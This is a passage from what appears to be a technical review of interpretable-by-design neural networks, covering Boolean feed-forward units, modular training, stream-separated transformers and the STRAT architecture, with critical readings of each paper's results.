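The replacement adds no parameters. With vectors of 768 numbers, an ordinary neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A pair has two sets of input weights, for A and B, and two sets of output weights, for its two results, so it has as many weights as two ordinary neurons. The pair is less flexible, though, because its results, A·B and A·(1 − B), always add up to A. It supplies one independent feature and one product, while two neurons would supply two independent features.

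A pair can also stop computing logical operations if B stays at ½ for every input. Both results are then A/2, and the pair acts like a single neuron with a bounded output.

### Why some ordinary neurons remain

The main model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Oskin trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with about 8.9 billion tokens in each pass. Each layer uses three quarters of its feed-forward capacity for 2,304 ordinary neurons and the rest for 384 Boolean pairs.

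Training became worse or failed as the Boolean share grew. A model with half its budget in Boolean pairs finished the first pass, but its perplexity was 21.6, compared with 19.0 for an ordinary model. At three quarters, training collapsed after about 136,000 of 272,687 steps, although the model had looked healthy at step 123,000. A fully Boolean model collapsed after about 16,000 steps. These are single runs, and a larger Boolean share didn't always lead to an earlier collapse, since a 95% Boolean model lasted longer than a 90% one.

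Oskin suspects that the sigmoid function σ causes the fully Boolean model to collapse. The slope of σ is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is ½ but less than 0.01 when A is 0.99. Once the operands get close to 0 or 1, very little of the training signal passes through the product, but the ordinary neurons give it another path. This explanation is unconfirmed. Adding a linear path around the Boolean units postponed the collapse to step 69,000. Rescaling the layer's output to a fixed size postponed it only to step 19,000, so large outputs are unlikely to be the whole cause.

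### Logic that erodes during training

The model with a 25% Boolean share predicts text almost as well as an ordinary one. Its perplexity was 19.11 after one pass and 18.36 after two, compared with 19.00 and 18.32 for the ordinary model. It did worse on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, and the gap grew from 1.9 percentage points after the first pass to 3.3 after the second. Some of the largest losses involved quantifiers and words such as "any", which often need a negation earlier in the sentence, so the built-in "not" evidently did not help with the grammar of negation.

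Oskin also found that the logic weakened. In the first layer, the average value of A·B fell steadily from 0.195 to 0.087 over the two passes. In deeper layers, B averaged about ½, which he interprets as pairs that had reverted to a single operand.

The average is a crude measure, however. A·B equals A/2 when B stays at ½, and after one pass the average of A·B was close to half the average of A in every layer Oskin reports, including the first (0.134 for A·B and 0.286 for A). Part of the decline could also be because A was active less often. His direct count is more convincing. He looked for pairs in which A responds to a limited set of tokens and B takes both high and low values on those tokens. He found fewer than ten among the model's 4,608 pairs, almost all in the first layer. In the clearest one, "A and B" responds to punctuation and common words such as "the", while "A and not B" responds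 to names such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo".

Removing all the Boolean units from the first layer raised the loss by 2.23, far more than removing those of any other layer. The model therefore depends on the units, but it may not depend on their logic, because removing them also removes everything they contribute through a single operand.

The same units kept performing logical operations in small feed-forward networks that Oskin trained to compute parity, a task that benefits from such operations. The share of units using both operands jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% when the networks learned the task. Single-layer Boolean networks could handle 8 bits, compared with 6 for ordinary ones. He did not train a network on facts and rules, where every rule with two premises needs an "and".

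### Conditions that last for a word or two

A·B combines conditions at one token, so it can't record that something occurred earlier in the sentence. Oskin added "self-forgetting quantifiers" for this purpose. Each computes a condition M between 0 and 1 at every token and carries it forward in two ways:

Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γEₜ₋₁)

Pₜ = (1 − λ)Mₜ + λPₜ₋₁

E is a fading version of "M held at some earlier token", and P is a fading version of "the share of earlier tokens where M held". The network learns separate rates γ and λ for each unit. Oskin started them at about 0.99, which gives E a half-life of 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life of E was 1.5 tokens, or a γ of about 0.63. At that rate, if M is 0.95 at "rather" and near zero afterwards, E falls to 0.60 at the next token and 0.38 at the one after.

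Four units in a late layer show what such a short memory is good for:

| The unit responds to | It raises the logit of |
|---|---|
| "more", "rather" | "than" |
| "made", "caused" | "by" |
| "turning", "put" | "into" |
| "neither", "either" | "or", "nor" |

Linguists say that the first word licenses the second, as "more" licenses "than". The "than" unit has an average M of 0.05 at "than" but 0.55 to 0.64 at "more" and "less". It therefore responds to the licensing word, not the word it predicts, and behaves like a rule with one premise. Oskin identified these units from the tokens that activate them and a logit-lens reading of their output weights, but did not remove them to see whether the predictions changed.

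With the quantifiers and a learned gate that sets how strongly each layer uses them, the BLiMP score rose from 78.8% to 81.0% after one pass, about level with the ordinary model's 80.7%. Quantifiers that never forget reached only 79.5%. Oskin did not check which kinds of sentence improved, so it is unclear whether the licensing units produced the gain.

He also reports that the logic now moved into deeper layers instead of fading, but the evidence is weak. The average of A·B in layer 8 rose from 0.008 to 0.014, but it was higher, at 0.025, in the model without quantifiers, whose logic had supposedly faded there.

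### Boolean attention

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, used the form of the feed-forward units for the values that attention heads copy. Two half-width matrices compute A and B at each token, and the head's value consists of A·B and A·(1 − B). Together these matrices are the same size as the one they replace. The queries, keys and softmax are unchanged, so a head averages over positions, whereas a head in Transformer Programs picks exactly one. For example, if "A and B" is 0.8 at one token and 0 at another, and a head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it passes on 0.6.

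The output weights remain unrestricted. In an earlier attempt, Oskin tied each head's output directly to the vocabulary so that a reader could see which words it promoted. The heads learned to produce much the same output for every input, because matching overall word frequencies was an easy way to lower the loss.

Operands can be bounded without being clear detectors. Oskin calls an operand selective if more than half its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across tokens is at least 0.003. In a model with no penalty on its feed-forward operands, at most 1% of them were selective. Adding a "crispness" penalty of v(1 − v) for each operand value v, which pushes values away from the middle, raised the share to 25%. In the attention layers of such models, about a third of the values were selective, mostly in the deeper half.

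The penalty has a flaw, which Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, explains with an identity. Over many tokens, the average penalty on an operand is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the operand's mean. An operand that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An operand that is always 0 also has a penalty of 0, although it detects nothing. In one model, the penalty left only 2% of feed-forward operands selective. A second penalty on operands with a variance below 0.003 raised this to 25%.

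Oskin then let each feed-forward unit learn its own blend of the Boolean operation and GELU. In the resulting model, 78% of feed-forward operands and 50% of attention operands were selective. No unit learned to use GELU alone, but the Boolean operation had an average weight of 0.81, so a formula such as "A and B" describes only part of what a typical unit computes.

The table gives accuracy in percent. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context.

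| Model | LAMBADA, one pass | BLiMP, one pass | LAMBADA, two passes | BLiMP, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 25.4 | 80.7 | 27.5 | 82.3 |
| 25% Boolean feed-forward | 26.2 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 79.0 |
| The same, with quantifiers and gates | 27.1 | 81.0 | 26.4 | 81.0 |
| Boolean attention, 25% named feed-forward units | 24.7 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 80.9 |
| Boolean attention, blended feed-forward units | 23.2 | 80.9 | – | – |

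Oskin describes the models as on par with ordinary ones. Each model was run only once, so small differences mean little. However, the model with the most selective operands has the lowest LAMBADA score, and every Boolean model does worse than the ordinary one after two passes. All of the models are tiny by current standards.

The limit on Boolean units is also less certain than it first seemed. Oskin mentions a fully Boolean feed-forward variant that finished training with only the crispness penalty, but still puts the limit at roughly half in the work on blended units.

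### How many units have a name

A selective operand is clearly true or false depending on the input, but the condition it represents may have no simple description. Oskin tested for meaning by applying the logit lens to the outputs of the feed-forward units in the blended model and checking whether the top-ranked tokens formed a recognisable category. Only 38.7% of the units passed. When a tuned lens was also tried, 65.3% passed with at least one of the two lenses, though some of that increase may come from giving each unit two chances to pass. Of the 72 attention heads in the deeper half of the model, 18 could be interpreted clearly.

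These percentages describe the units' outputs. A unit may clearly promote superlatives while its operands, A and B, remain obscure, and none of the three papers reports how many units have two nameable operands. The closest figure comes from models with bounded attention values and ordinary feed-forward layers. Oskin looked at the tokens that most activated selective value channels in a middle layer and judged that about half the channels were easy to interpret. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea". He concedes that operands are "still often polysemantic". For the earlier model with quantifiers, he estimated that nameable components held about 2% of all parameters.

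Many concepts are also spread over several units. Removing any single "A and B" unit from the blended model hardly changed the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65. Oskin then restored the output of a layer's units one direction at a time. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the effect, which suggests that the layer contains many copies of a few operations. In layers 9 and 10, recovering that much took about 256 directions. One unit could detect a newline perfectly, but detecting clause boundaries involved 21 units, none of which could replace the group.

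### Tracing a word to its units

Because every component adds to the residual stream, a researcher can calculate how much each one contributes to the logit of the chosen token. Oskin did this for the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model continued with "worst". About three quarters of the contributions came from attention heads and named feed-forward units. One of the largest came from a unit that promotes superlatives such as "most" and "greatest", where "worst" ranks ninth out of 50,257 tokens. Another came from a unit that promotes "not" and "less", where "worst" ranks 39th.

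Oskin reads this as "superlative and negation", but the model only adds the two contributions, and no unit computes their conjunction. The superlative unit computes "A and not B", where both A and B respond to determiners, words such as "the". Oskin does not claim to understand why this combination promotes superlatives. An ordinary model of the same size also had readable feed-forward outputs for superlatives and negative words on this prompt. Either model may have memorised the sentence, which opens a famous novel.

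The second example is clearer. Oskin retrained the blended model with a penalty on correlations between operands. After "The cat is much bigger", it predicted "than", with these main contributions:

- +2.9 from a feed-forward unit that responds to "longer" and "more"
- +2.9 from an attention head that reads "bigger"
- +1.9 from a feed-forward unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker"

The prediction had about 15 effective contributors, compared with 31 without the correlation penalty and 1,200 in an ordinary model. This works best for predictions that come mainly from feed-forward units. After "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components.

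### What the edits changed

Oskin edited units by adding a word's vector to their output weights, which promotes the word whenever the unit is active. He adjusted the edits to have equal effects where the unit was active, then measured how much the predictions changed elsewhere. This side effect was smaller for Boolean units than for ordinary neurons, by a factor of only 1.4 in the first three layers, 184 in layers 6 to 8, and 52 in layers 9 to 11. The Boolean edits were not much weaker overall, since the total change over all positions was only about 1.4 times smaller.

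Readability does not explain this advantage, because side effects tended to be larger in units with nameable outputs (a rank correlation of +0.48). They were smaller in units whose values stay close to 0 or 1 (−0.56). The correlation penalty also helped. With it, changing one concept required editing only one unit, instead of a median of 562 units that were active together.

In another experiment, Oskin wrote a conjunction into a single unit. He averaged the model's vectors for texts with and without "king", used the difference as the input weights for A, and did the same with "France" for B. A·B reached 0.35 when a text contained both and stayed at 0 otherwise. An ordinary neuron can also compute a conjunction, although Oskin says it can't. The one in the winter-day example computed "wet and cold" with max(0, wet + cold − 1). The advantage of Oskin's unit is that A and B can't exceed 1,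 so a very strong signal for "king" can't make up for a missing "France". The experiment showed that the unit can detect the combination, but Oskin did not test whether the model then wrote anything different.

### A text as nested implications

Tarau (2026), in *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction*, applies logic to the order of the tokens instead of to individual units. In intuitionistic logic, a proof of "p implies q" is a method for turning a proof of p into a proof of q. Tarau writes "the cat sits" as

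(the → cat) → sits

Modus ponens (if p and "p implies q" hold, so does q) yields "sits" from this formula and the prefix "the → cat". Placing the brackets on the left preserves word order, because (p → q) → r does not imply (q → p) → r. If they were on the right, swapping the first two words would make no difference, because p → (q → r) is equivalent to q → (p → r).

The proof alone doesn't predict anything, since the formula already contains "sits". If the program had also stored "the cat sleeps", modus ponens would yield "sleeps" too, and a trained network would have to choose between the two words.

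That network, the Arrow model, reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector h, which it updates as

hₜ₊₁ = LayerNorm(hₜ + U((Vᵀhₜ) ⊙ sₜ))

U and V are matrices shared by all tokens, sₜ is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that belongs to the current token, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and LayerNorm rescales the result. Each token transforms the current state, so the order of the tokens matters. For example, suppose V changes nothing, U swaps the two entries of a vector, "the" has s = (0.5, 0), and "cat" has s = (0, 0.5). Starting from (1, 0) and ignoring the rescaling, "the cat" gives (1, 0.5) and then (1.25, 0.5), while "cat the" leaves (1, 0) unchanged and then gives (1, 0.5).

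Tarau treats h as the state of a proof, but no entry of h stands for a particular proposition, and training can store anything there. He acknowledges that the update closely resembles a recurrent network that Sutskever, Martens and Hinton introduced in 2011. The logic motivates the architecture but does not make its vectors readable. Oskin's formulas at least specify what each Boolean operation does with its operands.

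The published results are corpus sizes and running times, with no perplexity and no comparison with a transformer, so they do not show how well the model predicts text. Tarau trained it separately on nine texts, including *War and Peace*, and deliberately let it memorise them. Training took four to ten minutes per text on one graphics card. To answer a query, the program finds sentences that contain the exact words, and the network only ranks the possible continuations, which takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The January version, *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication*, included a plan to measure how often a query returned the intended sentence, but the published results do not include this measurement.

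## Modular designs and separate streams for symbols and context

Oskin's designs fix what each unit computes. Limiting which parts of a network can exchange information can also make it easier to read, because each part, or module, then has a smaller job. Some researchers add a penalty during training and let modules emerge, without knowing beforehand what they will be. Others build named modules into the architecture before training, though these modules may still learn something unexpected.

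### Longer connections cost more

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training for the first approach. A layer of an ordinary network has no left or right. Exchanging two of its neurons, along with all their weights, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties on weights. In a brain, by contrast, a long connection takes up more energy and space than a short one. Liu and colleagues therefore give each neuron a position x between 0 and 1 along its layer. The length of a connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is

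d = A|x − x′| + y

where y is the distance between the layers and A sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

where the sum covers all connections, w is a connection's weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Biases have a similar penalty.) If A is 0, all connections are equally long and the penalty only makes the network sparse. For formulas, the researchers used A = 2 and y = 0.1. A connection straight up to the next layer then has a length of 0.1, and one that also crosses half the layer has a length of 1.1, so the same weight costs 11 times as much.

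Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections still in place. To prevent this, every 200 steps the procedure picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer. It swaps each of them with another neuron in the same layer, choosing the swap that reduces the penalty most, if any does. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network's output stays the same.

One network was trained to compute two unrelated formulas, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel parts, one connected to x₂ and x₄ and the other to x₁ and x₃. Another network was trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One of its layers had a single active neuron, whose value closely followed the quantity under the root. A reader can find this neuron by looking at a drawing of the network, without a probe. Training with the penalty raised the error from 0.0058 to 0.0074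 for the two formulas, and from 0.00012 to 0.0013 for the root.

Visible modules don't always have separate functions. A network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them lowered its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module were usually right, the vote would stay fairly accurate without one of them. It seems more likely that each module supplies evidence that is ambiguous without the other two.

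### A test with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested three hypotheses about how such training affects automatic circuit searches. It might help people look at small networks but contribute little to the search, it might speed up the search by narrowing it, or it might distort the network and make good circuits harder to find.

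He trained five small feed-forward networks to recognise handwritten digits and searched each for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines. For circles, he patched activations one at a time from an 8 into a run on a 3, and from a 6 into a run on a 5. The neurons that moved the output furthest towards the 8 or the 6 formed the circuit. He measured how far the circuit's logits were from the full network's, how many connections the circuit left out, and how long the search took.

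| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Absent connections, circles | Absent connections, lines | Seconds, circles | Seconds, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 95.4 | 86.5 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 95.6% | 94.3 | 86.1 |
| Sparsity penalty and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% | 95.8% | 94.8 | 86.9 |
| Length penalty | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 94.3 | 86.5 |
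| Length penalty and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 93.8 | 84.5 |

The full method did best on every measure, so Nainani accepted the second hypothesis and rejected the other two, but the search was only about 2% faster than with no penalty. Most of the improvement in logit difference came from sparsity, and for lines the full method's lead over a plain sparsity penalty (1.33 against 1.38) is much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.3 in each figure. He also trained only one network per method and calculated the uncertainty by resampling test images, so the small differences might not appear in another training run. Training with swaps needed about 1.5 times as much memory.

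It is also unclear whether the "circle" circuits detect circles. An 8 differs from a 3 in the strokes on its left side, and neurons that respond to those strokes would pass the same test.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and adds ways to find and describe the modules in the trained network. Liu and colleagues also applied their method to a two-layer transformer, but its task, inferring the slope of a line from one example, is very different from language modelling.

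### Two streams that meet at the output

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, fixed the separation before training. In an ordinary transformer, the identity of a token shares the residual stream with everything the layers add to it. Their Late Fusion Architecture keeps two streams. The token stream, T, holds the original vector of each token and stays the same in every layer. The context stream, E, starts at zero and collects what the layers write:

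E ← E + attention(Q, K, T) + feed-forward(T + E)

The queries and keys depend on both streams, but the values come only from T. The model adds the two streams only when it predicts the next token. Each attention head also has its own slice of the vector, which the other heads can't write to.

Freezing the token stream makes attention patterns more informative. If a head attends to the word "wet", it copies the vector for "wet", whereas a head in an ordinary transformer could be copying anything that earlier layers had stored at that position. But freezing the stream also prevents heads from copying derived facts. The deduction heads in the tree network find a child node and copy the parent that the first layer has stored there. With a frozen stream, they would copy only the child. An induction head would still work, because it copies the token itself and uses the stored information only to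 find it. Kerce and Fox did not test multi-step inference.

They trained four models with six layers each on simple children's stories.

| Model | What is separate | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Frozen tokens only | the two streams | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| Late fusion | the streams and the attention heads | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| Fully split | the streams, the attention heads and the feed-forward channels | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

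The late-fusion model's loss is 5.2% higher than the standard model's, which makes its perplexity about 10% higher. Its smaller size may explain some of the gap. Freezing the token stream raised the loss by only 1.6%, but Kerce and Fox report that it did not produce specialised heads by itself. Specialisation therefore depends on separating the heads as well as the streams.

### Finding the heads for pronouns and position

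Kerce and Fox tested what had become readable using sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should refer to the key, and versions with the two nouns swapped. For each head, they averaged the attention from the pronoun to the correct noun, separately for sentences where that noun came first and sentences where it came last. The difference between the two averages is the head's position dependence score.

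In the last layer, the highest score was 0.276 for the late-fusion model and 0.058 for the standard one. Seven late-fusion heads scored above 0.075, five of them in the last two layers. The standard model had three such heads, two of them in the first two layers. Kerce and Fox conclude that information about position stays separate until the end in their design and dissolves early in a standard transformer. But the score measures only where heads attend, so a low score in a late layer doesn't show that the standard model has lost that information. Other heads or the feed-forward layers may still be using it.

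The late-fusion model was hardly better than the standard model at identifying the right noun. Its best head attended most to the correct noun in 48.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the standard model's best head. But its best heads are close together, in the fourth and fifth layers, so a researcher knows where to look. More of its heads also kept preferring the same noun when the order changed, 42% on average compared with 19%, though this result comes from only three pairs of nouns. The figure for the fully split model was 11%, so more separation doesn't always give clearer heads. Some specialisation also arises without such restrictions, as the families of heads in Gemma show.

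Kerce and Fox then switched off the heads with high position scores. If position and meaning are separate, the pronoun should still attend more to the tool than to the container. They report the change in this preference as Cohen's d, the change divided by the standard deviation. It was −0.16 for late fusion, −0.30 for the standard model and −0.67 for the fully split model. The paper's abstract compares late fusion with the fully split model, which makes late fusion's advantage look larger than it is over a standard transformer.

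The preference fell by 86% in the late-fusion model, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, and by 66% in the fully split model, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The late-fusion model's d is small because its preference was small to begin with and its scores varied widely between sentences. A milder experiment, which switched off only the most position-dependent head, supports the design better. The preference rose by about 0.002 in the late-fusion model and fell by about 0.008 in the standard one.

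Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, also tried a compromise between separate and fully connected heads. Each pair of heads exchanges information through a single number, so a model with six heads has a table of 36 numbers that a person can read. This raised the loss by 2.5% compared with fully connected heads. Completely separating the attention heads raised it by 3.3%, and separating the feed-forward channels as well raised it by 7.9%. Using two streams raises the loss by about another 3%.

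Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores of trained models by up to 16, which brings softmax close to hard attention. The loss rose by 16–27%, but the models still produced working text. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that the models had learned discrete algorithms. However, the loss rose at least twice as much as it did under the strictest separation, so the models evidently still relied on blending information from several tokens.

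### Arithmetic with separate data and control

Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, divide the vector differently. Their architecture, STRAT, splits each vector into a Data part, which holds values such as the number 12, and a Type part, which holds the information that determines what happens to those values. A token's Type part starts out much like the role markers in Vompa and Tammet's networks.

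In the simplest version, attention reads and updates only the Type part. A gate then controls how the Data part changes:

Data ← Data + σ(W_gate Type + b) ⊙ (W_val Data)

The sigmoid σ keeps each gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The gate doesn't take the Data as input, so the size of a number can't influence which operation the network applies to it.

For example, take the sum 12 + 3 − 5. The Data part at each position consists of a value and an empty scratch space, so the 5 starts as (5, 0). Attention brings the nearest operator's type to each number. In one of the trained networks, a minus sign opens the gates, which add −1.01 times the value to the first entry and −0.85 times the value to the second. This turns (5, 0) into about (−0.06, −4.23). The output weights are 1.00 and 1.18, so the position contributes −5.03. If the gates for 12 and 3 stay fully closed, the total is 9.97. (Trained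 gates open and close less cleanly than this, which adds to the error.)

Lopes and colleagues also set the weights of an ordinary one-layer transformer by hand so that it does such sums exactly, with only six numbers in each vector. But when they trained 600 networks of this size in 12 variants, none learned that solution. The training numbers went up to 100, and the test numbers ranged from 2,000 to 5,000. The basic variant had a median error of 5,977, compared with 40 for STRAT with hand-set types. A network whose attention was fixed to the correct pattern still had a median error of 11,817, because the size of a number affected whether the network subtracted it.

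These results show that the separation helps very small networks. They don't justify the paper's broader claim that transformers fail at such tasks for reasons other than scale, because all the failed networks had vectors of six numbers.

STRAT's success on large numbers also follows partly from its design. The gates have no access to the numbers, so once they respond correctly to plus and minus, they do so for numbers of any size. The same restriction prevents this version from learning other kinds of arithmetic, such as subtracting a number only if it is greater than 10.

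### Learning from ten examples

In a harder test, Lopes and colleagues trained each network on only ten sums and repeated this 400 times per design. This time STRAT had to learn its own types, while the ordinary network received the correct types.

| Network | Median error on large numbers | Runs with an error below 100 | Runs with an error below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-layer transformer | 9,046 | 0% | 0% |
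| STRAT, four Type dimensions | 258 | 31% | 4% |

An error below 100 is strong evidence that a network adds and subtracts in the right places, since a wrong sign on a number around 3,500 would cause a far larger error. But the paper's claim that STRAT "converges to the correct logical mechanism" from ten examples holds for fewer than a third of the runs. Lopes and colleagues suggest that some sets of ten sums had too little variety in their operators.

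They then compared larger versions to transformers on 11 datasets, again with ten original examples per dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The shifted tests follow the same rules but have unusual inputs, such as Sudoku grids with very unevenly spread clues.

| Dataset | STRAT | Transformer | STRAT, shifted test | Transformer, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
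| Sudoku | 86.6 | 27.9 | 83.8 | 10.2 |
| SATLIB (3-SAT formulas) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe: has X won? | 98.2 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 60.5 |
| Parity of five bits | 96.9 | 84.6 | 97.1 | 44.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 93.5 | 67.5 | 91.1 | 55.8 |

For Sudoku, accuracy is the share of grids with every cell correct. The researchers turned the ten original puzzles into 60,000 training puzzles, nearly all different, by renumbering the digits and rearranging the rows and columns in each of 6,000 passes, always in ways that keep a puzzle valid. This also gave the networks information about the rules, because it showed which differences between puzzles don't matter. The Type part of each cell also includes its row, column and box, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow's network had to learn these relationships from solving traces. STRAT's 86.6% is a good result for ten original puzzles, but it doesn't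 show that ten puzzles are enough to discover the rules of Sudoku.

The inputs and altered puzzles can't explain STRAT's lead because the other transformer received the same ones. But that transformer's feed-forward layers had no gates, so the lead may come from the gates, the separation or both. The arithmetic comparison isolates the effect of the separation better because the ordinary networks there also had gates.

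The other tasks require less logic than their names suggest. In the SATLIB task, the network is given an assignment and doesn't have to find one that satisfies the formula. The input marks each literal as true or false, so the network only has to check that every clause contains a true literal, which Pan and colleagues' compiled solver does with one attention head. In the shifted test, each satisfying assignment had a near-copy with one variable changed so that it failed, and STRAT judged 99.96% of these assignments correctly. The SATBench dataset uses the same task. Six of the remaining datasets only require counting active features, for example to check whether at least three of seven are on.

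None of the 11 tasks requires a written derivation, and Lopes and colleagues report only accuracy for them. Their detailed readings of weights come from the arithmetic networks. On a related task of adding up only certain items on a list, they found that the network had given two categories of irrelevant items almost the same type. This result is readable because the network had learned to ignore both categories.

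### What a module's name can hide

In the 11 larger tests, "Data" and "Type" are no longer cleanly separated. The Type part of every dataset includes values that the rules apply to, such as the given digits in Sudoku, the truth values in the SAT tasks and the marks on the tic-tac-toe board. Lopes and colleagues defend this choice for Sudoku by arguing that a given digit belongs with control because it never changes and limits what can go elsewhere. But the explanation for STRAT's success at arithmetic was that control had no access to the values, which is not true in these tests. Lopes and colleagues report no version of the tests with the values in the Data part only.

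*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) raises a similar concern about earlier modular networks. A network may arrange its modules in a sensible-looking way because it has copied such arrangements from its training data, yet solve the problem differently from how the arrangement suggests. The paper therefore separates the question of whether modules make people feel that they understand a network from the question of whether their beliefs about it are true.

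Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by their function. They froze a trained network and learned an on-off switch for each weight, keeping on only the weights needed for one part of the task. In one experiment, the network had to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, a + b and c + d, dropping any hundreds. Both sums use the same operation, so a programmer would write one adder and use it for both.

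The networks had learned addition separately for each sum instead of using one module for both. In a feed-forward network, switching off the weights needed for the first sum lowered accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, accuracy on the first sum fell to 2% and accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. The first set of weights does compute addition, but calling it "the adder" would wrongly imply that the network uses it for both sums.

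When the researchers had a network do both addition and multiplication with the same inputs and outputs, it used partly separate weights for each. They concluded that networks tend to specialise but not to reuse what they have learned, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs arrive than on what the network does with them. One explanation they suggest is that the same weights have to both move information and transform it. STRAT's separate gates address this problem, though Lopes and colleagues did not test whether STRAT networks reuse a module.

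Removing a whole module can also give a misleading picture of it. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox tested a version in which attention writes to the token stream and the feed-forward layers write to the context stream. The token stream therefore also contains everything that attention has gathered from other words, which is context in the usual sense. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. They conclude that the token stream carries the essential information and the context stream refines it. The experiment shows that the two streams matter to different degrees, but it doesn't show that they separate tokens from context.

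Replacing the token stream with the vectors of random words raised the loss by 28%. Removing the stream raised it more, although the paper's text describes the replacement as more harmful.

Even the small arithmetic networks have to be read carefully. Lopes and colleagues found that some of them reverse the method described above, subtracting every number by default and opening the gates for addition. In one of these networks, a plus sign opens the gate even though the gate's weight for that sign, −2.41, suggests the opposite. Attention has already changed the plus marker from 1 to about −1.3, so multiplying it by the weight gives a positive number, about 3.1.
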